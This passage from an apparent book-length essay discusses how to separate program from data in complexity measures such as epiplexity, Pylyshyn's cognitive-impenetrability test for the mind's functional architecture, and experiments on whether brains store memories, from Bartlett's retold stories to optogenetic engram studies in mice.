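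One could try to choose the slack to suit the machine, but Bloem and colleagues know of no obvious way to do so. *Pushout Attachments and Conditional Complexity of Executable Models* (2026) reaches a similar result for a score that adds a model's errors to its weighted length. Changing the machine changes the best possible score by a limited amount, but this does not determine which model is right for a finite set of data. Choosing a model in practice still requires fixing a machine or a code.

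Bloem and colleagues also give a less technical argument, about an image file of Monet's painting of a sunrise. A good model of the file might be "an image", "a painting", "a Monet" or "this painting". They see no way for the file alone to determine which of these captures its structure and which captures too little or too much. Settling that would require further assumptions or a second sample from the same source. They present their general doubts as informal, and still consider two-part descriptions useful for ruling out bad models, such as one that treats the file as a recording of jazz.

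### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the line between program and data depend explicitly on an observer with limited computing power. They object that sophistication ignores computing time. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a short random key into a long string. The string therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, and with unlimited time one could find the key, but to anyone with realistic time limits and no key it looks like noise. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, raises the opposite problem. The rules of chess and the learning procedure are short, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained network contains little information, although it plays better than any person and its weights take up megabytes.

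Finzi and colleagues show that simply adding a time limit to sophistication doesn't work, because an interpreter with a timer could then serve as the model for every string, and every program part would be a small constant. Bloem and colleagues used the same device.

Their own definition concerns a random source X of n-bit strings instead of a single string. It considers every program P that can, within a time limit T, both calculate the probability of any string and generate samples. Among these, it selects the program P* with the smallest value of

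|P| + the average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of bits needed for the details. For example, a string to which P gives probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. If two programs tie, P* is the shorter one. The epiplexity of X is the length of P*, and its time-bounded entropy is the average number of bits needed for the details under P*. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

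Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate how much information training puts into them. The simpler method, a heuristic, adds up how much worse the network predicted during training than at the end. If it needed 10, 8, 7, 6 and 6 bits for five successive items, the excess over the final 6 is 4 + 2 + 1, or 7 bits. A stricter method trains a second network on data the first one generates, and adds up the differences between their predictions. It usually gives a figure several times lower, but the two methods rank datasets similarly. *Requential Coding* (2026), which presents the stricter method, notes that the method also counts information the network took in and later lost. The estimate therefore covers some of the network's history as well as its final state.

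The clearest experiment uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a rule. Finzi and colleagues ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Although the three rules are the same length, the models learned very different amounts of program from them. Rule 15 produces a simple periodic pattern that the models learned quickly, and both its epiplexity and its entropy were low. Rule 30 had maximal entropy but no epiplexity, because the models made no progress. Rule 54 had high epiplexity, and the models kept improving as they received more computing power.

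The order of the data also mattered. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games, giving either the moves and then the final position, or the reverse. The reverse order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from the reverse order did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. In another comparison, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images, where over 99% of the information counted as random. These results suggest that epiplexity reflects something of what networks learn. However, the networks were small, with at most 160 million parameters in the comparison of text, chess and images.

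A learner can also end up with a longer program than the one that produced its data. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a detective story. Its author may choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a reader has to reason from the clues to predict the name. In one of their tests, a program generated sequences from a table of probabilities but hid part of the table from the model. The model learned to use the visible part, as the generating program did, and also learned to infer the hidden part from the sequence, which the program did not do.

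More computing power can shrink the program part. On a version of the rule 54 task, epiplexity at first rose with the computing budget, probably because the networks were learning about moving patterns and their collisions. Past a certain budget it dropped abruptly, when it became feasible to apply the short rule step by step. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes the related point that the epiplexity of simulated market prices can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. The length of the program part can therefore differ between observers of the same data.

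### Whether epiplexity escapes the objections

Epiplexity avoids some of the objections to sophistication. It has no slack to choose, because it takes the shortest total description. Exact copies are no longer a problem when the source can produce many strings, since a model that prints one string gives all the others a probability of zero and so fails on average. The interpreter with a timer is presumably not a problem either, at least under realistic time limits, because it would have to search for the programs that print a string to give that string a probability, which takes far too long.

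Averaging over a source also supplies the extra samples that Bloem and colleagues wanted for the Monet, but someone has to choose the source. That is reasonable for web text, of which there is always more, but harder for a person or machine with a single history. The other histories such a person or machine might have had could include different teachers and a different language, or only the same lessons in different words, and the program part may depend on which histories one includes.

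Epiplexity still depends on the choice of universal machine. On a different machine, program lengths would shift by up to a constant. Running times would change too, so a program that just met the time limit might miss it. If two programs of very different lengths had nearly equal totals, either change could reverse which total was smaller, and the epiplexity would jump while the total barely moved. Bloem and colleagues made this argument against sophistication, and Finzi and colleagues do not answer it. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they prove only that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, while their estimates for some natural data grow much faster.

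A shift of a few thousand bits hardly matters when comparing large datasets, and epiplexity seems useful for that. It does not provide an observer-independent line between program and data, and Finzi and colleagues don't claim that it does. The part it counts as program is also far from source code in the narrow sense. Their estimates leave out the network's design, random starting point and training algorithm, because these take so few bits to specify. Those omitted parts are nearly everything that people wrote, and the remaining program is what the network learned from its data.

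## Whether the mind runs a program, 1958–2026

Every mathematical distinction between program and data depends on a choice of period, machine or observer. Cognitive scientists, who study the mind as a system that handles information, had some reason to hope for one that didn't depend on such a choice. If minds really run programs, experiments might show which part of a mind is fixed and which part it has learned or believes.

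The idea began as a comparison between brains and computers. In his lectures *The Computer and the Brain*, published posthumously in 1958, von Neumann compared the size, speed and precision of nerve cells with those of electronic computer components. Such a comparison doesn't imply that thinking is computing, but over the next two decades many psychologists came to believe that it is. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked people to think aloud while solving problems, then looked for the smallest set of operations that would account for most of the steps. They treated a program built from those operations as a theory of what the person was doing.

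The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn set out what the literal claim requires. His *Computation and cognition* (1980) held that computers and people are both physical systems whose behaviour follows rules that act on symbols. His lecture notes *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998) give a simple example. Someone knows that John is married to Mary or to Susan, learns that he isn't married to Susan, and concludes that he is married to Mary. The same step leads from "P or Q" and "not Q" to "P", so a machine can carry it out using only the shapes of the symbols, without any information about marriage.

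If the mind runs a program, something has to carry out the program's smallest steps without running a further program. Pylyshyn called this the functional architecture, a term from computer science for the basic resources available to a programmer. It consists of the mind's fixed capacities, such as its basic operations and the way it stores and finds symbols. It doesn't include a person's beliefs, goals and methods on a particular occasion.

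A theorist who could put any operation into the architecture could explain anything. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his 1984 book, Pylyshyn gives "find the winning move" as an example of a basic operation that would make an explanation trivial. Theorists can't simply adopt an ordinary computer's operations either, because engineers chose those for commercial and technical reasons. The choice of operations matters because it limits which programs the architecture can run directly. Turing's tape machine, for instance, can't fetch a symbol by its address in one step. It can imitate a machine that does, but then the imitated machine runs the program.

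### Pylyshyn's test

Pylyshyn proposed that an operation belongs to the functional architecture only if beliefs and goals cannot alter it. He called such operations cognitively impenetrable. A belief's effect counts as penetration only if the change makes sense given what the person believes, as when someone who thinks an imagined object is heavy imagines it moving slowly.

Pylyshyn explains the reasoning with a sealed box that sends out electrical blips. A double blip normally comes before a single one, but after a certain longer pattern the order is reversed. A program that reproduces this behaviour would be easy to write, but it would reveal almost nothing about how the box works. The box is sending English words in Morse code, in which a single blip is *e*, a double blip is *i* and the longer pattern is *c*. The regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box sends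 German words instead, the regularity disappears, although the wiring is the same.

Pylyshyn used the same reasoning against a well-known finding about mental images. Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues had people memorise a map, picture it and concentrate on one place. The further away a second place was, the longer people took to "see" it. Most researchers concluded that mental images are laid out in some kind of space, which would be a fact about the architecture. Pylyshyn's group asked people to imagine a light going out in one place and coming on in another, and the times no longer depended on distance. He concluded that people in the first experiment had been imagining what it is like to scan a real map, because they took that to be the task. The result shows that the delay is optional, but it doesn't rule out a spatial image across which attention can jump.

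Timing can still provide evidence about the steps of a program. In an experiment by Saul Sternberg, people memorised a few letters and then said whether another letter was among them. Each extra letter in the memorised set added about the same amount of time to the response, which suggests that people check the letters one by one. If they stopped on finding a match, the extra time per letter should be about half as long for "yes" answers as for "no" answers. It was the same for both, so they apparently checked the whole set every time. But a search that examines all the letters at once and slows down as the set grows could produce similar times.

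The Müller-Lyer illusion seems to pass Pylyshyn's test, which image scanning failed. Two lines are the same length, but the one with fins that spread outwards from its ends looks longer than the one with fins that fold back over the line. *Modularity of Mind* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009, revised 2025) describes how it still looks longer after the viewer has measured both. Measuring changes the viewer's judgement of the lengths but not how the lines look. By Pylyshyn's test, the judgement therefore depends on belief, and the process behind the appearance is a candidate for the functional architecture.

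An operation that one belief fails to alter is only a candidate for being basic, because another belief might alter it. If a belief does alter it in a way that makes sense, the operation is not basic. Pylyshyn accepted that his methods could show when an operation needs further analysis but could never show that the analysis had gone far enough.

Some critics thought that the test would let almost nothing into the architecture, since beliefs affect even the stomach. Someone who hears of a coming tax inspection may produce more stomach acid. Pylyshyn replied that this depends on what else the person believes. Someone who thought that inspectors give prizes for tidy accounts would stay calm. The person infers a threat from the news, and some resulting mental state has a fixed physical effect. The belief changes the amount of acid but not how digestion works, because digestion responds to acid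 by ordinary chemistry, whatever caused it.

He said much the same about a robot that replaces its own faulty chips. Its program determines when to replace one, but the new circuit also depends on which chips are in the storage bin. A complete explanation needs both the program and the physical facts.

### A learned skill

Typing shows how the test applies to practised skills. A beginner looks for E next to W because she believes it is there. If a friend says that somebody has swapped the E and R keys, she reaches for the new place. An expert told the same thing will probably keep hitting the old key for a while. She believes the friend, but the fast routine that moves her fingers doesn't use that belief. If she slows down and thinks about each letter, she can type correctly.

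By Pylyshyn's test, the beginner's search depends on beliefs, while the expert's fast routine may have become part of her functional architecture. Pylyshyn allowed for this change, comparing practice to running part of a program through an optimising compiler, which turns it into an efficient routine. This resembles specialisation, because the expert no longer looks up where E is, just as the cube program no longer looks up the number 3.

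The functional architecture can therefore contain some of a person's history, and the test does not separate what is inborn from what is learned. Pylyshyn said that growing up, illness and perhaps long repetition can all change the architecture. He excluded only changes that come from finding something out. If those changed the architecture too, a theorist would need further rules to explain the change and another fixed architecture to carry them out.

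### Perception and slow learning

Whether perception resists belief is disputed. In one experiment, listeners heard a sentence in which a noise hid the first sound of a word ending in "eel". They heard "wheel" if the sentence said it was on the axle, and "peel" if it was on the orange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as evidence that hearing speech draws on context.

In *Modular architectures and informational encapsulation*, Stokes and Bergeron identify four ways defenders of impenetrability explain such results. People may misremember what they perceived. Their beliefs may have directed their attention, so they took in something different. They may perceive the same thing as everyone else and judge it differently. Or the perceptual system may have adjusted without using any beliefs. A defender could apply the last explanation to the missing sound and say that the language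 system itself links "axle" with "wheel", whatever the listener believes about axles. Stokes and Bergeron argue that some cases fit none of these explanations, and that in these cases a belief or desire affects experience by a route inside the mind.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who worked with Pylyshyn, defended a related idea called informational encapsulation. A system is encapsulated if it can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind. This is stricter than impenetrability. When people watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", they hear "da", so hearing speech may use information from the eyes even if beliefs can't influence it. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) argued that perception can involve inference and still be encapsulated. For example, the visual system might infer the length of a line from its surroundings without access to what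 the viewer learned by measuring it.

In 1984, Pylyshyn claimed only that perception contains a fixed component. He wrote that belief certainly affects perception as a whole, because what people see something as depends on what they know and expect. In *Is vision continuous with cognition?* (1999), he argued that visual perception is impenetrable, but he defended this only for early vision, the first stages of visual processing. Stokes and Bergeron correctly object that impenetrable early vision would not make visual experience impenetrable. Their objection doesn't undermine the test, because it implies only that less of perception belongs to the architecture.

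Slow learning is a harder problem. Marshall Segall and colleagues reported in 1966 that Western adults are more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion than adults from other cultures, and that some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari are nearly immune. Within a culture, children are more susceptible than adults. Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich concluded that years of experience can change how the lines look, even though no belief can change it immediately. They added that experience seems to have this effect only during a certain stage of childhood. Defenders reply that vision may develop as they think language does, with a child's surroundings determining which language the child learns and an inborn system determining what kinds of language a child can learn.

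This reply protects the claim that adult vision resists belief, but it leaves a kind of case that the test does not settle. If a child's visual system adapts to its surroundings, it changes in a way that makes sense given the evidence, much as beliefs do, but the child need not believe anything about lines or corners. Pylyshyn contrasted learning a fact with changes due to maturation and repetition, and this kind of learning shares features with both kinds of change.

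The bit predictor has the same problem in a simpler form. While copy A is learning, its counts resemble beliefs and its updating rule resembles architecture, but once an engineer switches off the updating, the counts are as fixed as the rule. The test likewise shows what is fixed in a mind at a certain age, and the answer may have been different earlier. An experiment replaces the theorist's choice of what to call fixed, but somebody still has to choose when to run it.

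### Connection strengths that do the work of rules and facts

In the 1980s, a movement called connectionism challenged the assumption that minds operate on symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, describe its models as networks of simple units. Each unit typically adds up the activity that reaches it and becomes active if the sum is high enough. Each connection between units has a weight, which determines how strongly one unit affects the other. Apart from the units' current activity, the weights are the network's only memory.

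The past tense of English verbs shows how weights can serve as both rules and facts. Most verbs add *-ed*, but "go" becomes "went". A conventional program could store a rule for regular verbs and a list of exceptions. A toy network could instead have one unit that is active for every verb and another that is active only for "go", both connected to a unit that adds *-ed*. If the first connection has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −2, the sum for "walk" is 1, so the network adds *-ed*. For "go" the sum is 1 − 2 = −1, so it doesn't.

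The general rule and the exception are now two numbers of the same kind, and the same training procedure could have produced both. One can still tell them apart here because each unit does only one thing. In a larger network, each weight may affect hundreds of verbs, and there may be no single weight for the rule or the exception. The psychologist David Rumelhart, a leading connectionist, hoped that a single process of this kind would account for both regular and exceptional behaviour.

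Such a network is hard to fit into Pylyshyn's division. The way units add up activity is presumably architecture. The weights hold what the network has learned, so they function partly as beliefs. But outside training, a new input changes the network's activity and not its weights, so by his test the weights look more like architecture.

Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the dispute was about whether mental representations have parts, not about explicit rules. A conventional symbol machine can have some of its rules built in, rather than written down for it to consult. They also did not deny that the brain is a network of nerve cells, because one can build a symbol machine out of such a network, as connectionists agreed.

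A symbol machine and a connectionist network get from "A and B" to "A" in different ways. The symbol machine writes down the expression "A and B", which contains the expression "A", and a single operation copies out the first part of any expression of that form. In the simplest connectionist network, a unit that stands for "A and B" activates another that stands for "A". The first unit's label contains an "A", but the unit has no such part, and erasing all the labels would not change how the network behaves.

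Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that because human thought is systematic, it needs representations with parts. Someone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. We would expect this if both thoughts are arrangements of the same symbols, but a network that gives each thought its own unit could easily have one without the other. They concluded that connectionism fails as a theory of thinking, although it might describe how the brain implements a symbol machine.

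Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument shows that a network need not be systematic, but it leaves open whether training can make one systematic. The large neural networks of 2026 write working programs and mathematical proofs, which they couldn't do without recombining familiar parts in new ways. Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that such networks must have come to implement a symbol machine. That may be so, but it needs evidence from inside the networks, because if reasoning well were enough to make a network count as a symbol machine, no network could be a counterexample.

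### The quarrel over the computer metaphor

Other critics object to the comparison with computers altogether. Marcus (2015), in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*, replies that they usually have in mind only the serial machine that loads a program into memory and executes it step by step. Modern processors do many things at once, as brains do, and most early computers worked with continuous quantities, as brains may. To the objection that computers have no emotions, he answers that the parts of the brain that regulate emotion seem to transform inputs into outputs much as other parts do.

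Marcus suggests a field programmable gate array as a better starting point. This is a chip with many small blocks that engineers can configure separately, so that one does arithmetic while another looks things up in a table. The configuration determines what the chip computes, and many blocks can work at once. Marcus and two colleagues proposed that the brain might similarly combine a set of basic operations, such as building sequences and passing information between regions.

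These replies show that a brain could be a computer without resembling a laptop, but they are less successful at showing that it is one. Marcus describes the brain as a machine that processes information in lawful, systematic ways, but a thermostat arguably does that too. He acknowledges that the question is partly one of definition and that the idea will prove useful only if it guides research.

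*Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), by the neuroscientist Romain Brette, criticises the common statement that nerve cells "encode" features of the world. Suppose a cell fires 30 times a second when an animal sees a vertical bar and 10 times a second when it sees a horizontal one. An experimenter can work out the bar's direction from the firing rate and may call the rate a code. But if a brighter horizontal bar also makes the cell fire 30 times a second, the rate indicates direction only to someone who knows the brightness. The experimenter knows the brightness because she set it, but the rest of the brain can't work out the direction from this cell alone. Calling the rate a code therefore suggests that the brain reads a message, when an observer has only found a correlation.

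This warning is sound for single cells, but other cells may respond to brightness, and a group of cells together could settle what one leaves open. Experimenters can also test whether the brain uses the signal by changing the firing and observing whether the animal behaves as if the bar had turned. In *Brains as Computers*, Brette (2022) further objects that talk of codes assumes that one part of the brain encodes and another decodes. A successful experiment would show that the firing matters to behaviour, but not that the brain is divided in this way.

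Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap argued in 2022 that the dispute over whether the brain is a computer comes from two meanings of "computer". Many critics mean a device that carries out stored instructions one after another, and brains are clearly not like that. Computer scientists, they wrote, mean any physical machinery that could in principle compute every function an algorithm can compute. By that definition, the brain is literally a computer, since a person with enough time and paper could follow any program, and networks of nerve cells can probably do whatever artificial networks can.

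Brette answers that "in principle" hides the most important part of the definition, which is that a computer is programmable. Someone could in principle assemble a large pile of electronic components into a circuit for any computable function, but the pile would be a computer only if it came with machinery that built the right circuit from a user's instructions. He accepts that an educated person who follows written instructions is a computer in a trivial sense. A cat is not, because it can't program itself to play chess, even if someone could make it play by rewiring its brain.

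Brette is right that the cat does not already have a capacity that appears only after rewiring. But a machine can run a program without being programmable. Turing's machine for printing 0 and 1 alternately follows a fixed table that no input can replace, and a brain might similarly follow a program that nobody can replace. Richards and Lillicrap are right that people use "computer" in different ways, but choosing a definition does not settle whether the mind runs a program.

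Brette also considers the suggestion that the strengths of the connections between nerve cells are the brain's program. He objects that this assumes a fixed set of processes acting on a separate set of changeable elements, whereas a living brain continually rebuilds all its parts. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a permanent boundary between the two, but less of one for Pylyshyn, who needed the architecture to stay the same only while beliefs and goals change. A part the brain rebuilds over months can stay fixed for the second or so it takes to understand a sentence.

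According to Brette, comparing the brain to a computer seems natural partly because computing borrowed terms such as "computer" and "memory" from descriptions of people. Saying that the brain computes then means that all thinking consists of steps like those of an educated person doing sums, which is far from obvious. This history helps explain why the comparison is appealing, but it doesn't show that the comparison is false. Turing modelled his machines on a person calculating, but his definition also applies to things that are nothing like people.

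Brette's most useful demand is that anyone who claims the brain runs an algorithm identify elementary operations that the brain itself performs. A computer can predict the planets' positions with an algorithm, but the planets only obey physical laws and don't carry out the algorithm. Similarly, equations describe how the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane changes, and a computer solves them in many small steps that the cell does not take. Pylyshyn, who defended the literal view, made the same demand when he asked for the functional architecture. The basic operations that Marcus and his colleagues proposed are candidates, though Marcus offered them only as a starting point for research.

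## Whether brains store memories, 1980–2026

Storing and fetching are obvious candidates for elementary operations of the brain, because every ordinary computer performs them and people already describe remembering in those words. But computer storage has four properties that a programmer who saves a number can count on.

A number stored in a computer's memory has an address, so a program can fetch it without knowing anything else about it. The program gets an exact copy of what was stored, and the stored number stays the same however often it is read. The memory is separate from the processor, which fetches the number, works on it and sends back the result. These facts describe how the machine behaves, whatever its circuits do. In the main memory of most computers, reading a bit drains the charge that represents it, but the circuit restores the charge at once, so programs are unaffected.

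Brains may have some of these features and lack others.

### The storehouse view

The storehouse view holds that remembering means retrieving an item that has not changed since it was stored. This view is much older than computers, and John Locke wrote of memory as the storehouse of our ideas in 1690. In *Memory metaphors and the real-life/laboratory controversy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) describe a 1980 survey in which the psychologist Henry Roediger listed 36 metaphors for memory, from Plato to modern times. Roediger found no general conception to rival that of a mental space where people keep and search for memories. In *Implicit and explicit memory models*, he argued that almost all formal theories of memory share this assumption with everyday talk.

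According to Koriat and Goldsmith, the storehouse view shaped how psychologists measured memory. In a typical laboratory experiment, people study a list of words and the experimenter counts how many they recall. If "hat" and "gun" are both on the list, recalling either one scores a point, and most studies ignore words that people wrongly add. In court, it would matter whether a witness remembered the hat or the gun, and whether there had been a gun at all. Koriat and Goldsmith therefore described a rival correspondence metaphor, in which a memory is a description of the past and is judged by how well it fits what happened.

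The two standards can rank people differently. Suppose a room contained ten objects. One witness names five of them and nothing else. Another names fourteen objects, only seven of which were in the room. The second witness recalled more of the objects, but the first was more accurate.

Koriat and Goldsmith doubted that any psychologist still held the storehouse view in its strict form, though many designed experiments as if they did. In *The correspondence metaphor of memory*, their reply to commentators, they wanted to keep the storehouse metaphor alongside others. That seems reasonable, because the correspondence metaphor is a way to judge remembering, not a theory of how it works. A brain that kept perfect records and a brain that rebuilt the past from a few hints could sometimes be equally accurate. But their mistakes should differ. A damaged record has gaps or nonsense in it, while a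 brain that rebuilds the past should make plausible mistakes.

### Retold stories

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett collected such mistakes in experiments he began in 1913 and published in his book *Remembering* in 1932. Wagoner describes the best known one in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*. People read a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", twice at their normal speed. They wrote it out from memory about 15 minutes later, and again at longer and longer intervals, in one case after ten years.

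In the story, two young men are hunting seals when a war party comes up the river in canoes. One of the young men joins the fight. He hears a warrior say that the young man has been hit, but he feels nothing and decides that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

Few people reproduced this accurately. Canoes became boats, and hunting seals became fishing. The place names changed and then disappeared. Many people took the black thing to be the man's breath, and at least one wrote that it was his soul. Another decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, which made the story easier to follow. Often a person mentioned such an interpretation only in comments on the first attempt, but in later attempts it had replaced the original detail.

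Bartlett concluded that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction". He wrote that people put things in a storehouse hoping to find them "exactly as they were when first stored away", and he thought memory was nothing like that.

Bartlett's methods were loose by later standards. He published selected examples without statistics, and Roediger complained that his book did not contain a single true experiment. Bergman and Roediger (1999) repeated the work properly in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* They used the same story and tested people after 15 minutes, a week and, where they could still reach them, six months. Over time, people forgot more, and distortions made up a growing proportion of what they recalled.

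Bartlett had picked a story that he expected to change. In a 1959 study that Wagoner describes, people passed stories along a chain, each retelling the previous person's version. Adding connections to fill the gaps in "The War of the Ghosts" helped it survive retelling, and a story about secretaries, with familiar people and events, survived better still. A story also loses more when passed along a chain than it does in one person's memory. *Bartlett revisited* compared the two using lists of words. The number of correct words stayed constant when the same person recalled a list repeatedly, but fell sharply when one person passed the list to the next.

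In *Misremembering Bartlett*, Ost and Costall argue that textbooks, and sometimes Bartlett himself, turned these results into the much stronger claim that memory is always unreliable. One woman in his experiments could still give two of the story's proper names about ten years later. Bartlett admitted that such cases look very much like the reactivation of a trace. Some exact details can therefore last for years in a memory that has otherwise changed.

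### Leading questions

Bartlett's readers changed the story unprompted. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, tested whether the wording of a question could change what people remembered. They showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, using a different verb for each of five groups of nine. The groups' average estimates differed.

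| Verb in the question | Average estimate (miles per hour) |
|---|---|
| smashed | 40.8 |
| collided | 39.3 |
| bumped | 38.1 |
| hit | 34.0 |
| contacted | 31.8 |

The verb affected the students' speed estimates more than the real speed did. On average, they estimated 37.7 miles per hour for a staged crash at 20 and 36.1 for one of the crashes at 40.

A student hesitating between 30 and 40 miles per hour might have taken a hint from the word "smashed" without any change in her memory. Loftus and Palmer therefore ran a second experiment, in which 150 students watched one film. Fifty got the question with "smashed", fifty got it with "hit", and fifty got no question about speed. A week later, the students said whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, against 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group not asked about speed. The gap remained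 among students who had given similar speed estimates. Of those who had estimated between 6 and 10 miles per hour, 27% of the "smashed" group and 9% of the "hit" group reported glass. Loftus and Palmer proposed that people merge what they saw with what they hear afterwards and can no longer tell the two apart.

The effect on speed estimates has not replicated well. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, showed a nine-second accident to 1,204 people in all. They compared "smashed" with "hit" and then with the much milder "contacted", and found no overall difference either time. They did not ask the follow-up question about glass a week later, so they did not test the more interesting half of the original study. Several earlier attempts to replicate the effect on speed estimates had also failed.

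Zwaan's *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope* describes preparations for a large replication in about 20 languages. In an interview for that project, Loftus recalled that the students may have heard breaking glass on the soundtrack. If they did, some of those who answered yes were drawing on a sound they had actually heard. But all three groups watched the same film, so the sound alone could not explain why one group said yes more than twice as often as the others.

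Even a reliable effect would not prove that the question had altered a stored memory. In 1985 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza pointed out that people might keep the original memory and still give the suggested answer, or might never have noticed the detail and so accept what they were told. They showed people slides that included an object such as a hammer, and later mentioned a screwdriver instead. When these people had to choose between a hammer and a wrench, they did about as well as people who had heard nothing misleading. If the suggestion had erased the memory of the hammer, they should have done worse.

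So people cannot count on getting an unchanged copy back, and to that extent human memory lacks this feature of computer storage. Bartlett's experiments are the better evidence for this, since Bergman and Roediger replicated them. Neither kind of experiment can show whether the brain has altered its record or has kept a sound record and reads it badly.

### The dollar bill

*The empty brain* (Epstein, 2016) concludes from such failures that there is no record at all. The psychologist Robert Epstein often asks a student to draw a dollar bill on the board from memory, in as much detail as possible. He then covers the drawing, tapes up a real bill and asks the student to copy it. An intern, Jinny Hyun, made both drawings for the essay. She had seen dollar bills thousands of times, but her drawing from memory was much worse than her copy. Epstein argues that if her brain had stored a representation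 of the bill, she could have retrieved it and drawn from that.

He expects the reply that Hyun had never tried to memorise the bill. He says that trying would only have prepared her better to draw it, as a pianist gets better at a concerto without storing a copy of the sheet music. On his account, experience changes the brain in an orderly way that later lets a person sing a song or recite a poem, without any storage or retrieval.

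The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit answers in *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer* that even a bad drawing needs information from somewhere. He could draw a recognisable dollar bill, but not the mineral fletcherite, which he has never seen, even in a picture. Seeing dollar bills must have changed something in his brain, and he thinks it reasonable to say that whatever changed stores the information. The information need not be stored in one place. In an artificial neural network, information about a face is spread over many connections, and damaging some of them does not remove it completely.

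Shallit is right about the drawing, since a poor copy shows that a record is incomplete or hard to use. A computer that had kept only a small, blurred image of the bill would also produce a poor copy. Epstein is right that the brain need not contain anything like a picture, but he accepts that experience changed Hyun's brain in a way that lets her draw the bill, and that is what Shallit means by storage.

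Epstein uses "store" to mean keeping a copy, while Shallit uses it to mean any lasting change that carries information about the past. The bit predictor stores its past bits only in Shallit's sense. Shallit's argument shows that people have a state that depends on their history, but not how much of that history one could recover from the state.

### Switching on a memory

Epstein also wrote that nobody has the slightest idea how the brain changes when someone learns a song. That may be fair for songs, but by 2016 biologists could find and switch on some of the cells involved in a mouse's fear of a particular place.

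In 2012, Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues altered mice so that cells in one part of the hippocampus, a region important for new memories, would make a light-sensitive protein if active during a chosen period. During that period the mice received electric shocks in a box. Later, in a different box where the mice had no reason to be afraid, the researchers shone light on the labelled cells through an optical fibre, and the mice froze, as frightened mice do. Mice did not freeze if their cells had been labelled during a visit without shocks.

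The same laboratory then made mice fear a harmless place. The researchers labelled the cells that were active while a mouse explored one box, then switched those cells on while it received shocks in another. When the mouse was put back in the first box, where it had never been shocked, it froze. In 2019 Gisella Vetere and colleagues left out the experience altogether. They stimulated the nerve endings that normally respond to a certain smell, together with a pathway that signals either reward or punishment. The mice later sought out or avoided the real smell, depending on which pathway had been stimulated. They were in the state that a particular history would have left, although they had never had that history.

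According to the best-known theory of how such a state lasts, learning strengthens synapses, the junctions through which one nerve cell affects another. Tomás Ryan and colleagues tested this in 2015. They labelled cells while mice learned to fear a box, and immediately afterwards gave some of the mice a drug that stops cells making new proteins. The next day these mice showed little fear of the box, and their labelled cells lacked the stronger synapses found in untreated mice. But when the researchers switched the labelled cells on with light, the treated mice froze about as much as the untreated ones, even though by the usual account the drug had prevented the memory from forming.

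The memory, or enough of it to cause fear, had survived without the strengthening. Ryan and colleagues suggested that the pattern of connections among the labelled cells holds the information, and that stronger synapses make normal recall possible. In 2025, Marco Uytiepo and colleagues used electron microscopes to reconstruct part of the mouse hippocampus about a week after learning. Cells that had been active together during learning showed no strong preference for connecting to each other. Instead, they had made more contacts in which one nerve ending reaches several other cells, including cells that had not taken part. This makes it less likely that a memory is a group of cells wired specially to one another, though the study examined only one pathway at one time after learning.

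Freezing is also a crude measure, because a mouse that stands still may be remembering the box or may only be afraid. The light experiments therefore show that particular cells hold some lasting result of an experience and can bring back its effect on behaviour. They are weaker evidence that those cells contain a description of what happened.

### What recall does to a memory

Several experiments suggest that recalling something changes what a person will recall next time, whereas a program can read a file repeatedly without changing it.

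Bartlett noted in *Experiments on Remembering*, a chapter of his 1932 book, that a person's version of a story became fixed very quickly if the retellings came close together, and could go on changing almost indefinitely if they were far apart. Wagoner describes a 1955 study in which Kay read the original story aloud again after each retelling, over six sessions. People could hear their own mistakes, but each new version still resembled their first one. Kay concluded that most of the reconstruction happens when a person first understands and retells a story. This leaves it unclear whether the first retelling caused the errors or only revealed how the person had understood the story to begin with.

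Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, found that recall generally improves from one test to the next when the tests are close together and gets worse when they are far apart. Recalling a story might strengthen the memory of it, but recall could also improve without any change to the stored memory, because each test gives the person another chance to find a detail they missed earlier.

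Experiments with rats are more direct. In 2000 Karim Nader and colleagues taught rats that a tone came before a shock. A day later they played the tone once, as a reminder, and immediately injected a drug that blocks protein production into the amygdala, a region involved in fear. When tested again, these rats were much less afraid of the tone. Rats that got the drug without the reminder were as afraid as before. Something about recalling the settled memory had made it vulnerable to disruption again.

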